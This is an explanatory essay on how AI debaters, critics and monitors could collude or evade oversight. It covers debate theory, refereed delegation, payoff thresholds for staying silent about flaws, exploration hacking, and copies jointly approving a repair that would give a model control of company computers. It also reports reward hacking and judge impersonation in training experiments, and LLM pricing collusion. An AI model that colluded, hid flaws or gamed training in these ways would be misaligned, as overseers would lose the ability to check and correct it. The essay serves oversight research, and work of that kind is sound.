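An operator can isolate a copy of a language model by removing the earlier messages from its context, the text it receives as input. This is much easier than separating people, who can't forget what they have heard. But the operator has to meet several conditions for the isolation to work.

- The copies must share no memory. Besides the model's own stored memories, this includes notes, folders and code repositories that one copy can write to and another can read.
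- A copy's context must end at the disputed statement. A summary of the later debate could reveal as much as the debate itself, and so could another copy's answer or a file that has changed since.
- A question must not reveal other questions or their purpose. "Does 'the iceberg' include the air?" is safe. Adding "when you say that water spills over" would tell the copy which claim is under attack.
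- The timing must carry no information. Babai and colleagues note that a verifier can ensure this by fixing in advance who sends each message and when.

The condition on questions is probably the hardest to meet in a debate, because the debater who writes them has seen everything. An honest debater has good reason to avoid giving hints, but one secretly working with its opponent could plant them. Yang's rule would prevent some of this by forbidding any question to one copy that depends on another copy's answer, but it would also rule out many useful follow-up questions. A compromise would let debaters adapt their questions but require them to choose from a fixed list of forms, such as asking whether a term includes a particular thing.

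Barnes and colleagues propose a way to detect leaked context when the debaters are people. Each team has two members, one of whom waits outside. If a debater suspects that an opponent has tailored an answer to the later debate, the opponent's partner comes in, sees the debate only up to the disputed statement, and answers the same question. The suspicious debater's partner then sees both answers, and their team wins the debate if that partner correctly guesses which one came from the opponent's partner. The researchers hadn't tried this version when they described it.

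An operator could adapt the idea to check the wording of questions by showing each question to fresh copies and asking them to guess which part of the argument is under attack. If they guess better than chance, the question reveals too much. If they don't, it may still contain a hint, because the copies could guess badly on purpose to preserve a hidden signal.

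## Debaters with opposed interests

Isolation protects the judge during cross-examination, but in the basic form of debate each debater reads everything the other writes and could send signals through the transcript. The judge's protection therefore has to come from the payoffs, which are set so that whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

### How opposed payoffs help a weak judge

Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a strong program's move is good, but can ask another copy of the program for a countermove, then a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and anyone can count the score. A single game follows only one path through an enormous tree of possible moves, but it is still informative because either player would have left that path if that player had a better move.

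To make this precise, they replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that can check a finished debate quickly. Suppose Ana wants the judge to say yes to a question $q$ and Ben wants a no. If only Ana may speak, she needs a statement that $H$ accepts. If Ben may reply, she needs a statement that survives every possible reply. With more turns, the condition for a yes becomes

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2\, \forall x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots) = 1.$$

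In words, Ana has an opening statement after which she can answer each of Ben's replies, whatever they are, so that $H$ accepts. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, questions of this form cover all of PSPACE, the problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input.

The result assumes optimal play, which would require both debaters to search the whole tree. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy for real models. They hope that in practice, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters will tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only their own.

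### Finding one false step among 1,024

Refereed delegation is a close cryptographic counterpart to debate. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, consider a client who has several servers run the same computation. The client can work out the correct answer if at least one server is honest, even without knowing which one.

Suppose the task is to count the prime numbers up to 1,024, an example adapted from Irving and colleagues. The computation has 1,024 steps, each of which tests the next number and adds one to the count if it is prime. Ana's server reports 172 primes and Ben's reports 173. The client repeatedly asks both servers for their running counts at the midpoint of the range where the disagreement must have started.

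| Question | Count up to | Ana | Ben | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 97 | 97 | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | 135 | 135 | 769 to 1,024 |
| 3 | 896 | 154 | 154 | 897 to 1,024 |
| 4 | 960 | 162 | 162 | 961 to 1,024 |
| 5 | 992 | 167 | 167 | 993 to 1,024 |
| 6 | 1,008 | 168 | 169 | 993 to 1,008 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 168 | 168 | 1,001 to 1,008 |
| 8 | 1,004 | 168 | 169 | 1,001 to 1,004 |
| 9 | 1,002 | 168 | 169 | 1,001 to 1,002 |
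| 10 | 1,001 | 168 | 169 | 1,001 |

After ten questions, only one step is left to check. Both servers counted 168 primes up to 1,000, but Ben's server also counted 1,001 as a prime. The client tests that number, finds that it equals 7 × 11 × 13, and rejects Ben's answer.

A running count is short enough to send, but a real program's memory may fill gigabytes, so the servers can send a hash of the memory instead. A hash is a short fingerprint that two different contents practically never share. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin that handles Windows programs and tested it on commercial clouds.

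The method works because all of an honest server's counts are right. If Ana is honest, Ben's count is also right wherever the two agree, so his error must be in the step where their counts first differ. With more servers, the client can settle disputes pair by pair and drop whichever server loses. An honest server never loses, so the client gets the right answer even if 99 servers out of 100 are corrupt. A majority vote would fail with far fewer corrupt servers, because it doesn't let the client check anything.

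This is the one-honest-party assumption, under which at least one participant, not known in advance, follows the honest strategy. The guarantee fails without it. If Ana and Ben both report the false answer 173, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. If they report 173 and 174, both false, the client catches one of them but may believe the other.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) applies the idea to choosing the better of two AI models. Suppose the models predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. In a simple version, two provers each report what they claim is the true result for every protein in a sample. If their reports differ, the client picks one disputed protein, runs that experiment, and accepts all the other results from the prover who was right about it. One experiment is enough however large the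 sample, but only because the client assumes that one of the provers is honest about everything.

### Challengers who stop checking

Some blockchain systems settle disputes in this way. Computation on the main blockchain is expensive, so optimistic rollups such as Arbitrum process transactions elsewhere and post the results to it. A result becomes final unless somebody challenges it within a fixed period, often about a week. After a challenge, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step, and a smart contract on the main blockchain decides who is right. This procedure is called a fraud proof. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* gives protocols, with security proofs, that use a smart contract as the referee.

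These systems need only one honest challenger, but that challenger has to check the results. Suppose checking a result costs 1 and exposing a false one earns 500. Checking is then profitable only if more than one result in 500 is false. If penalties make fraud rarer than that, challengers who care only about profit will stop checking, and fraud becomes safe again.

Suppose a fraudster gains 1,000 if nobody checks and loses a deposit of 9,000 if somebody does. Fraud pays whenever the chance of a check is below 10 percent. With one fraudster and one challenger, neither can settle on a fixed choice. In equilibrium, the challenger checks one result in ten, one result in 500 is false, and nine frauds in ten succeed. A larger deposit would make fraud rarer only if the challenger received some of it, because otherwise the challenger would check less often.

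An operator can plant false results and pay people to find them, so that checking stays worthwhile even when real fraud is rare. Some users will also check because their own money is at stake.

Debate avoids idle challengers by giving each debater a reason to attack every answer the other gives. But a critic facing a correct answer can win only by misleading the judge, so it may invent errors rather than miss real ones.

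### Assuming an honest party and training one

The client in refereed delegation assumes that at least one server is honest. This is often reasonable, because a server that runs the program as written will report the right count even if its owner would profit from a false one.

Many theorems about debate have a similar form. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as valid if an honest debater can force the right verdict whatever the opponent does. The definition doesn't guarantee that either debater will be honest. Proponents hope that training will produce an honest debater, because training rewards winning and honesty is supposed to be the winning strategy.

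*Refereed Learning* considers the same substitution. Its definition requires one honest prover, but Canetti and colleagues observe that such protocols often seem to work when both provers are self-interested and have opposing goals. As evidence, they mention a refereed delegation protocol in commercial use among competing parties. They add that the rewards for winning and for exposing the other prover's inconsistencies must be large enough, and the penalties for a prover who is exposed must be harsh.

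To see what opposed payoffs can achieve, suppose two debaters, Ana and Ben, get +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Ana has given a false answer, and Ben knows of a flaw in it that would convince the judge.

| | Ben objects | Ben stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's payoff | −1 | +1 |
| Ben's payoff | +1 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

If Ben stayed silent, Ana would gain two points and he would lose two, so the total would still be zero. A bribe can't make both better off, because Ana would have to pay him at least 2, which is everything she gains. So as long as both debaters care only about the game, no joint plan can benefit both, even if they can enforce agreements. The two cloud companies under the Prisoner's contract, by contrast, each earned more if both cheated, and only the fear of betrayal kept them honest.

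### When a false verdict is worth something outside the game

Now suppose the debate is about whether a software repair is safe, and Ben has an aim that the flawed repair would serve. Let $v$ be the value of the false verdict to him, in the same units as the payoffs. He gets 1 if he objects and $v - 1$ if he stays silent, so silence pays when

$$v - 1 > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } v > 2.$$

If objecting costs nothing, the threshold doesn't depend on how good the judge is. Suppose a valid objection convinces the judge only with probability $p$. Objecting then brings Ben less on average, but he also keeps his chance of getting $v$, since the judge may accept the false answer anyway. These effects cancel out. If finding and explaining the flaw costs him an effort $e$, however, the threshold falls to

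$$2 - \frac{e}{p}.$$

If objecting takes an effort of 0.3 and the judge accepts 30 percent of valid objections, a debater does better by staying silent once $v$ is above 1. A debater therefore needs less outside reason to stay silent when objecting is hard and the judge often rejects valid objections, much as a blockchain challenger needs little reason to stop checking.

Holland and colleagues use a similar formula, in which a debater's utility is its success in the game plus a hidden objective weighted by $\lambda$. The debater they study keeps winning, but a debater with $v$ above 2 would gain enough from its hidden objective to lose on purpose.

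The threshold of 2 applies to a single debate without side payments. Suppose Ana and Ben each value a false verdict at 0.5. If Ben stays silent instead of objecting, Ana gains 2.5 and Ben loses 1.5. If she pays him 2 to stay silent, both end up 0.5 better off. With enforceable payments, they can make such a deal whenever their outside values add up to more than zero.

Ana and Ben may not even need money to collude. If Ben stays silent when Ana gives a false answer in one debate, she can return the favor in the next. Each then wins once and loses once, for a total score of zero, and the judge accepts two false answers. Evenly matched honest debaters would also average zero, so an operator couldn't detect the arrangement from Ana's and Ben's scores. The operator can make this arrangement harder by giving debaters no memory of earlier debates.

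### Whether training would remove outside values

Training on the game's reward could make outside values irrelevant. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how. One model learned to play both a solver, who answers a competition maths problem, and a critic, who argues that the answer is wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of votes that accepted the answer, and the critic's was $1 - r$.

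During training, the system kept the earlier part of a debate fixed and sampled several versions of the next turn. If the solver has made a mistake, a critique that exposes it will usually score higher than one that lets it pass, so training makes exposing mistakes more likely. This discourages collusion because training compares one debater's options while the other's statement stays the same.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training could overcome instructions to mislead. They told the solver to give wrong answers and, in one version, told the critic to make the judge reach the wrong conclusion, which meant defending wrong answers and attacking correct ones. At first the solver often obeyed, though it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. The critic frequently missed obvious errors or conceded to flawed maths.

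Through training, the solver learned to ignore the instruction to mislead, and it solved the problems instead. Its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without any such instructions. But the critic continued to invent arithmetic errors and bluff, and the judge often believed it.

The difference may come from what the solver and the critic were each told to do. A solver usually loses reward for wrong answers, so its instruction to give them conflicted with its reward on almost every problem. The critic's instruction conflicted with its reward only when the solver was wrong. When the solver was right, the critic's instruction and reward both favoured a false attack. As the solver improved, training corrected the critic less often.

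Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test because a prompt is easier to override than an aim the model acquired in training. Training on game reward might also leave outside values in place, for two reasons.

Training can reinforce an objection only if the model sometimes raises it. If a model never points out a certain kind of flaw, the training process can't compare the results of pointing it out with those of staying silent. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model holds back in this way to avoid being changed.

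A model may also try to win during training because it predicts that losing would change its aims, and then act on those aims once training stops. Its training scores would look the same as those of a model whose only aim is to win.

Rewarding a model for winning debates could even give it values beyond the game, since it may learn to pursue something that merely tends to accompany winning, such as pleasing the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, both debaters had the same weights, so both would probably have acquired the same value. Models from different developers are less likely to favor the same false verdict, but they may also be worse at cross-examining each other.

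### Making the honest strategy affordable

Debaters with perfectly opposed interests may still be dishonest if honesty is too difficult. Suppose Ana supports a false answer with ten subclaims, and neither she nor her opponent, Ben, can tell which one is false. In older forms of debate, Ben has to name the false subclaim, and a guess has only a one in ten chance of being right. Such obfuscated arguments give debaters an incentive to be dishonest, because an honest opponent can know that an argument is flawed and still lose.

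*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Ben's task. Ana still divides her argument into subclaims, but Ben now assigns each one a probability of being true, here 90 percent. Ana must then choose a subclaim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If she can't tell which subclaim is false, she can't reliably find a bad estimate. Ben can therefore use his estimates to show that her argument is unreliable without locating the flaw.

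The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent subclaims that must all be true. If the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9 percent, the chance that they are all true is only 37 percent. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't change its conclusion.

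In code review, a programmer could meet the stability requirement by supplying many overlapping tests, so that little depends on any single one. If no stable argument exists, the judge may reject a true claim but is still protected against accepting false ones. A later version of the main theorem corrected an error in the first version's definition of stability.

The paper's definition of success is the part most relevant to collusion. A protocol succeeds if every equilibrium of the game leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. This is a stronger requirement than the existence of a winning honest strategy, because it also covers debaters who care only about their payoffs. But it assumes that Ben responds to Ana's strategy in a way that maximizes, or nearly maximizes, his payoff within the game. The theorem doesn't cover the case where he values a false verdict and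 so may give her subclaims high probabilities and let the argument pass.

*Debate is efficient with your time* reduces the judge's work instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every question debate can settle efficiently, the judge has to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. But reading less makes the verdict depend more on an opponent who wants to expose mistakes. If one debater writes out a false computation and the opponent accepts it, or points to a correct step, the judge never sees the error.

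### What a safety case has to assume about the debaters

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. Debate is supposed to train the agent to be honest, and training continues while the company uses the agent.

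The argument works only if both debaters reach an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither could earn much more with any other policy. Ordinary signs of convergence, such as scores that stop improving, don't establish this, because two debaters that both avoid a certain objection would also have stable scores. Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. Nobody knows how to provide robust guarantees of this kind, and the paper says that a strong safety case isn't possible with current techniques.

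One of their ideas for such evidence is to freeze one debater and continue training the other against it, which could also help expose collusion. If a frozen solver had been winning with false answers and further training quickly taught the critic to beat it, the earlier critic had probably been missing objections it could have made. The test wouldn't work if the critic still avoided those objections during training, so training a critic from a different model might be better.

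For important results, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating the agent's research paper several times and using it only if it is judged true in every debate. This helps against random errors but adds little if the debaters stay silent about the same flaw every time.

The judge also must not collude with the debaters. People can't judge every debate, so the sketch uses an AI model that simulates human judgement. Buhl and colleagues consider the possibility that this model misrepresents human views, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They suggest using a judge too weak to scheme, since the judge doesn't need superhuman abilities. They also say the argument could fail if separate runs of the agent coordinate.

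### What the tests measured

Most experiments test whether debate helps a judge, using debaters that researchers have told to disagree. In the original debate paper, Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge and gave it only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how language models of different strengths performed as debaters and judges. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger models were better judges but hardly better debaters, which is encouraging for oversight. From such results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if trusted models supervised stronger ones in steps, up to a model 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. On the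 Elo scale, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. The estimate was 51.7 percent for debate and at most 13.5 percent for three other oversight games. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, but they do not study that problem.

In a preliminary experiment for *Confirmation bias*, people answered difficult questions with help from a language model. They were right 69 percent of the time, or 73 percent if they also saw an AI-written argument for each answer. The model alone scored 75 percent, so even people who read both arguments did no better than if they had simply trusted it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recorded what judges believed beforehand, and those who started out less confident benefited more from debate.

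*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used detective stories in which one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, both working from the same evidence. In *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) studied debates without the fixed structure that the theorems rely on.

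In their main experiment, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters on opposed rewards. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so adding the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost all its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

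But the rewards didn't make the critic honest. Even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack nearly everything. In early trials without a word limit, it beat the solver on almost every problem by writing long critiques that impressed the judge.

| Test | What set the debaters against each other | Could it have revealed collusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | Instructions to argue against each other | No, they assumed real opposition |
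| *Confirmation bias* | Arguments written for each answer | No, the two sides didn't interact |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | Assigned suspects | Not reliably, weak arguments could have other causes |
| Kenton and colleagues, main experiment | Opposed training rewards | Only in part, the debaters had no known reason to collude |
| Kenton and colleagues, both told to mislead | Opposed rewards against shared instructions | Yes, but only collusion caused by a prompt |

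A low score wouldn't be enough to show collusion, because a critic that misses a flaw on purpose looks the same as one that can't find it. Researchers need a separate measure of what the critic can detect. Kenton and colleagues got one by training the critic to label solutions as right or wrong, using the known answers. It learned to label them accurately, although it was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. If a critic labeled a solution as wrong when asked alone but defended it in a debate, that would be much stronger evidence of collusion.

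Researchers could also create the outside value themselves by giving both debaters an extra reward $v$ whenever the judge accepts a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues score a clear win as 1 and a clear loss as 0, so critics should begin to gain from staying silent when $v$ exceeds 1. If critics went silent at much lower values, that would suggest they had learned to take turns winning or already had some other reason to prefer a false verdict.

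## Cooperation between AIs without any messages

Even if an operator blocks all communication between two copies of a model, they may still arrive at the same plan because they reason alike. Suppose a company has two copies, Ana and Ben, review a software repair in separate sessions. The repair contains a flaw that would give the model control of the company's computers. The company rejects the repair if either copy reports the flaw, but both might approve it, each expecting the other to do the same. That outcome depends on four premises.

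- Shared goal: the copies want something that the company doesn't, and the flaw would help them get it.
- Prediction: each copy can predict what the other will do.
- Preference: each would rather have both approve the repair than report the flaw.
- No pull towards honesty: nothing makes reporting the more natural choice for two systems that are trying to match each other.

Prediction and preference work together. Say a copy values honest reporting at $h$ and a joint approval at $g$, and loses $c$ if it approves the repair while the other reports it. If it thinks the other will approve with probability $p$, approving is the better choice when

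$$pg - (1-p)c > h, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{h+c}{g+c}.$$

With $h = 1$, $g = 4$ and $c = 5$, a copy has to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate. If the penalty rises to 20, it has to be 87.5 percent sure. But if the flaw is worth 100 to the copies and the penalty is still 5, a 6 percent chance that the other will cooperate is enough. Doubts about each other therefore deter the copies less when the flaw is worth more to them.

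Adding reviewers makes each one less sure that all the others will approve, but only if they decide independently. With ten independent reviewers, each would have to be about 96 percent likely to approve for there to be a two-thirds chance that the other nine all approve. If the reviewers are copies that always make the same choice, ten are no harder to coordinate than two.

### Focal points

People are good at matching each other's choices without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes asking 42 people to name heads or tails, with an imagined prize if their partner named the same side. Thirty-six chose heads, so two respondents picked at random would have matched about three times in four. He also asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place or time. Most chose the information booth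 at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

Schelling called such answers focal points. They depend on shared background. His respondents, for example, lived in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains arrive at Grand Central. Copies of a model share far more background than those respondents did, and even models from different developers have learned from much of the same text.

The truth can be a focal point too, because people can work it out separately. In 2014 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed using this to supply a blockchain with facts such as exchange rates. His SchellingCoin would pay participants whose reports fell near the middle of all the reports.

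He later described an attack on such schemes. Suppose voters get 10 for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises 11 to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if that answer loses. A vote for the false answer then earns 10 if it wins and 11 if it loses, while a vote for the truth earns 10 or nothing. If everyone follows these incentives, the false answer wins and the briber pays nothing. The voters only have to trust the promise, much as colluders have to trust a contract that penalises defectors.

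How strongly Ana and Ben are drawn to honesty depends on what the company asks. If it asks each of them to describe in detail what the repaired program does, then to agree on a false description they would have to pick the same one out of countless possibilities. If it asks only for a yes or no, they can agree on approval as easily as on the truth.

But copies that approved everything would be caught as soon as the company planted known flaws. Ana and Ben would have to approve only the flaws that serve their goal, and both would have to recognise the same ones. They would probably choose the same flaws if they saw the same evidence. The company can make this harder by giving the code to one and the test results to the other, although each then also has less evidence when it reviews the repair honestly.

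### Whether copies should expect to choose alike

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invited 20 people to play a prisoner's dilemma for his column in *Scientific American*. Each player made a single choice, which applied to their pairings with all 19 others. The table shows a player's winnings from each pairing, in dollars.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
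| The player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The player defects | 5 | 1 |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do. Hofstadter argued that equally rational players in the same position will all reach the same conclusion, so each should choose as if choosing for everyone. By this reasoning, which he called superrationality, they should cooperate, because each wins $57 if all 20 cooperate and $19 if all defect.

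Fourteen players defected and won $43 each, while the six who cooperated won $15 each. Hofstadter had picked people he expected to follow the argument, so the result is evidence against assuming that intelligent players will coordinate by reasoning about each other.

Copies of a model have a better reason to expect agreement than Hofstadter's friends did. Still, they may receive different instructions, and models usually choose their words partly at random. If each copy independently approves a certain flaw 90 percent of the time, both approve it only 81 percent of the time. Decision theorists also disagree about whether a copy should treat its partner's choice as fixed or as varying with its own, and nobody has settled which way a trained model would reason. Even when similarity makes the copies' choices match, it doesn't favour dishonesty over honesty.

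*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* outlines a version of the argument for AIs that aren't copies. Poor reasoners make different mistakes, but good reasoners act more alike because a given situation and set of goals has a correct action. This makes it easier for very capable systems to predict each other. But when the best action depends on what the other system does, there may be several correct answers, and better reasoning alone may not be enough to choose between them.

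### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) replaced expectations about the other player with a program that can be checked. Each player submits a program to play the game, and each program can read the other's text. For example, Ana might submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

If Ben submits the same program, both cooperate and each wins 3 under Hofstadter's payoffs. If Ben submits anything else, Ana's program defects, and he wins at most 1. Ana faces the same choice, so neither can gain by switching. The programs cooperate in a single round, without messages or outside penalties. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone.

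This program is fragile because one extra space in Ben's text makes it defect. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) gives a more tolerant one. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the other program's simulated move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates outright, after about 20 steps on average. Every program earlier in the chain copies that move, so the two original programs both cooperate, even if different people wrote them.

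A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no model can read like a short program. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano expects early advanced systems to be so messy that they can understand each other only as people would, by observing behaviour. If two reviewers are copies of the same model, however, knowing this could replace comparing their texts. The company can keep them from knowing it by not telling reviewers who their partners are and sometimes using a different model. A reviewer that followed Tennenholtz's rule would then have no grounds to cooperate.

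### Drexler and Yudkowsky on whether advanced AIs would collude

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that such precautions fail against sufficiently intelligent systems, which could act as a single agent even if they wanted different things. He imagines an AI that designs tiny machines and secretly wants to make staples, and a second AI that checks the designs and secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing the universe equally with any checker that approves its designs. A checker that could verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code would approve the designs.

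In a simpler version, the designer hides the code of a new AI in its design, and this new AI will visibly divide everything between the two. This doesn't require an unusual decision theory, but it does require a channel, which is the design that carries the offer.

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the overseers to children who govern a city of sociopaths. The children can reward informers from a treasure chest, but only until the sociopaths can seize it. The page adds that AIs asked to help align a superintelligence would be helping to end their own chance of taking control. This means $g$ in the formula above is very large, which makes even a risky attempt at collusion worthwhile.

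Eric Drexler, who has long argued for building AI as many specialised services, thinks designers can readily prevent collusion. He published this case in 2019 and repeated it in "Applying superintelligence without collusion" (2022) and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). The table pairs his conditions with the designs he recommends.

| Collusion is easier when the systems | Collusion is harder when the systems | Recommended design |
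|---|---|---|
| Are few | Are many | Have several systems compete to propose answers |
| Can succeed even if some defect | Fail if any one defects | Add critics, any one of which could expose a deception |
| Have similar histories and goals | Have different histories and opposed goals | Give proposers and critics conflicting tasks |
| Communicate freely | Have few channels | Connect only the parts that need it |
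| Decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | Decide once and see little | Use fixed models that keep no history |
| All know these facts about one another | Lack shared knowledge of their situation | Train each on what its task requires |

Most of these conditions make it harder for the systems to predict each other. A reviewer that doesn't know who the other reviewers are, what they have seen or what they want can't be confident that they will cover for it. Opposed tasks also make the systems less likely to share a goal, but only if training makes each system care about its task. Using more systems is the weakest safeguard, because it adds nothing if they are copies.

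Drexler and Yudkowsky are partly discussing different claims. Drexler argues that some arrangements would prevent collusion, which can be true even if many others would fail. Yudkowsky grants that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but doubts that they could protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler answers that systems with narrow tasks can still excel at engineering, planning and testing defences. They disagree about how capable an AI must be to be useful, and whether collusion becomes hard to prevent before AIs reach that level.

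### What training selects for

Christiano raises a different objection, about how developers produce these systems. In *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), he describes two agents, Ana and Ben, who can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 and the agent who interfered gains 1. If both steal and neither interferes, each gets 1, but if only Ana interferes, she gets 2 and Ben loses 2. Each therefore has a reason to stop the other.

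He then lists ways they might still collude. They could make binding commitments or take revenge the next day. If they meet only once, they might read each other's reasoning, and if they can't do that, they might already know how the other thinks or be able to simulate it. He allows that there may be other loopholes.

All these routes assume agents that choose with an eye to how their choice affects the other. Ordinary training doesn't reward that directly. Let $B_i$ be the situation in round $i$, including whatever the other agent did, and let $\ell$ be the loss, a score that training tries to make small. Under simplifying assumptions, the sequence of models $f_i$ that training produces satisfies

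$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ell(f_i(B_i), B_i) \leq \sum_{i=1}^{T} \ell(f'(B_i), B_i) + R(T)$$

for any fixed alternative $f'$, where $R(T)$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. The comparison keeps the situations as they were. If an agent that interfered would have scored better in those situations, training moves the model towards interfering, even if this provokes the other agent later.

Christiano's 2022 essay criticises Yudkowsky for focusing on the AIs' incentives. If training can search for a critic that raises compelling objections, a developer doesn't need to persuade the critic to be honest. The developer still needs to recognise a good objection, but Christiano treats whether that is possible as a separate question from whether AIs would cooperate.

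The guarantee also depends on the search always finding the best available model, which training a neural network doesn't ensure. Christiano considers the possibility that the easiest way to do well at many tasks is to become a sophisticated agent whose own reasoning favours collusion. Such an agent might interfere during training and cooperate afterwards. He also agrees that people who combine several agents with conflicting long-term goals should expect only a compromise between those goals. His optimism applies to systems trained to focus on an immediate task.

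### Sellers that keep prices high

Pricing experiments offer some evidence about what current models do when they can't message each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds. Each model saw past prices and its own results and could leave notes for its later self, but couldn't send messages to its competitor. The instructions asked for high long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

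The temptation is easy to calculate from the experiment's standard demand formula. The table gives profit per 100 potential customers when each unit costs 1 to supply.

| Prices | Ana's profit | Ben's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Both charge 1.92, as a single monopolist would | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Ana charges 1.66 and Ben 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

Ana gains 7.3 by undercutting Ben once, but if he then returns to the competitive price for good, she loses 11.5 in every later round. Fish and colleagues found that the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that concern about starting a price war was part of the reason. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the models' instructions had a large effect on how far prices rose above that level.

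Older pricing algorithms could also learn to cooperate without messages, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that they often needed long training and that competitors might exploit them. Language models need no market-specific training. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found similar behaviour when models chose how much of several products to sell. The models divided the market between them.

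These sellers exchanged no messages, but they made repeated decisions and could see each other's actions, which are conditions Drexler warns about. A price that everyone sees can serve as an offer or a threat. The experiments are therefore a reason to worry about monitors that see each other's verdicts over many tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about two reviewers that each decide once and never learn what the other did. The sellers' instructions also gave them a shared interest in high prices, whereas monitors would have to acquire a shared interest in some other way.

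### Conventions that nobody proposed

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied coordination among language models whose interests did not conflict. They put the models into groups of 24 to 200 and repeatedly paired them at random. Each member of a pair picked a name from a list, and both earned points if the names matched. Each model remembered only its own last few encounters and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

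The groups nevertheless settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others even when individual models had shown no preference for them at the start, so the bias came from the interaction. A large enough minority that always used another name could also switch the whole group to that name.

A company that rewarded monitors for agreeing, and told them after each case whether they had agreed, would create similar conditions. The monitors might settle on a convention unrelated to whether a repair was safe, and testing each monitor alone might not reveal it. But these models needed feedback to find a common name, and without feedback two systems can rely only on what they already share.

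AI agents don't always report one another to people. Rodriguez (2026) describes an incident in which agents did not, but those agents had found a way to communicate.

### When a group counts as one agent

Testing Yudkowsky's claim that several AIs could act as one requires a definition of acting as one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers one. It defines a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, which treats the group as one rational decision-maker with one goal, correctly predicts its behaviour. The model's predictions must stay correct when someone changes the circumstances, for example by altering a member's payoffs.

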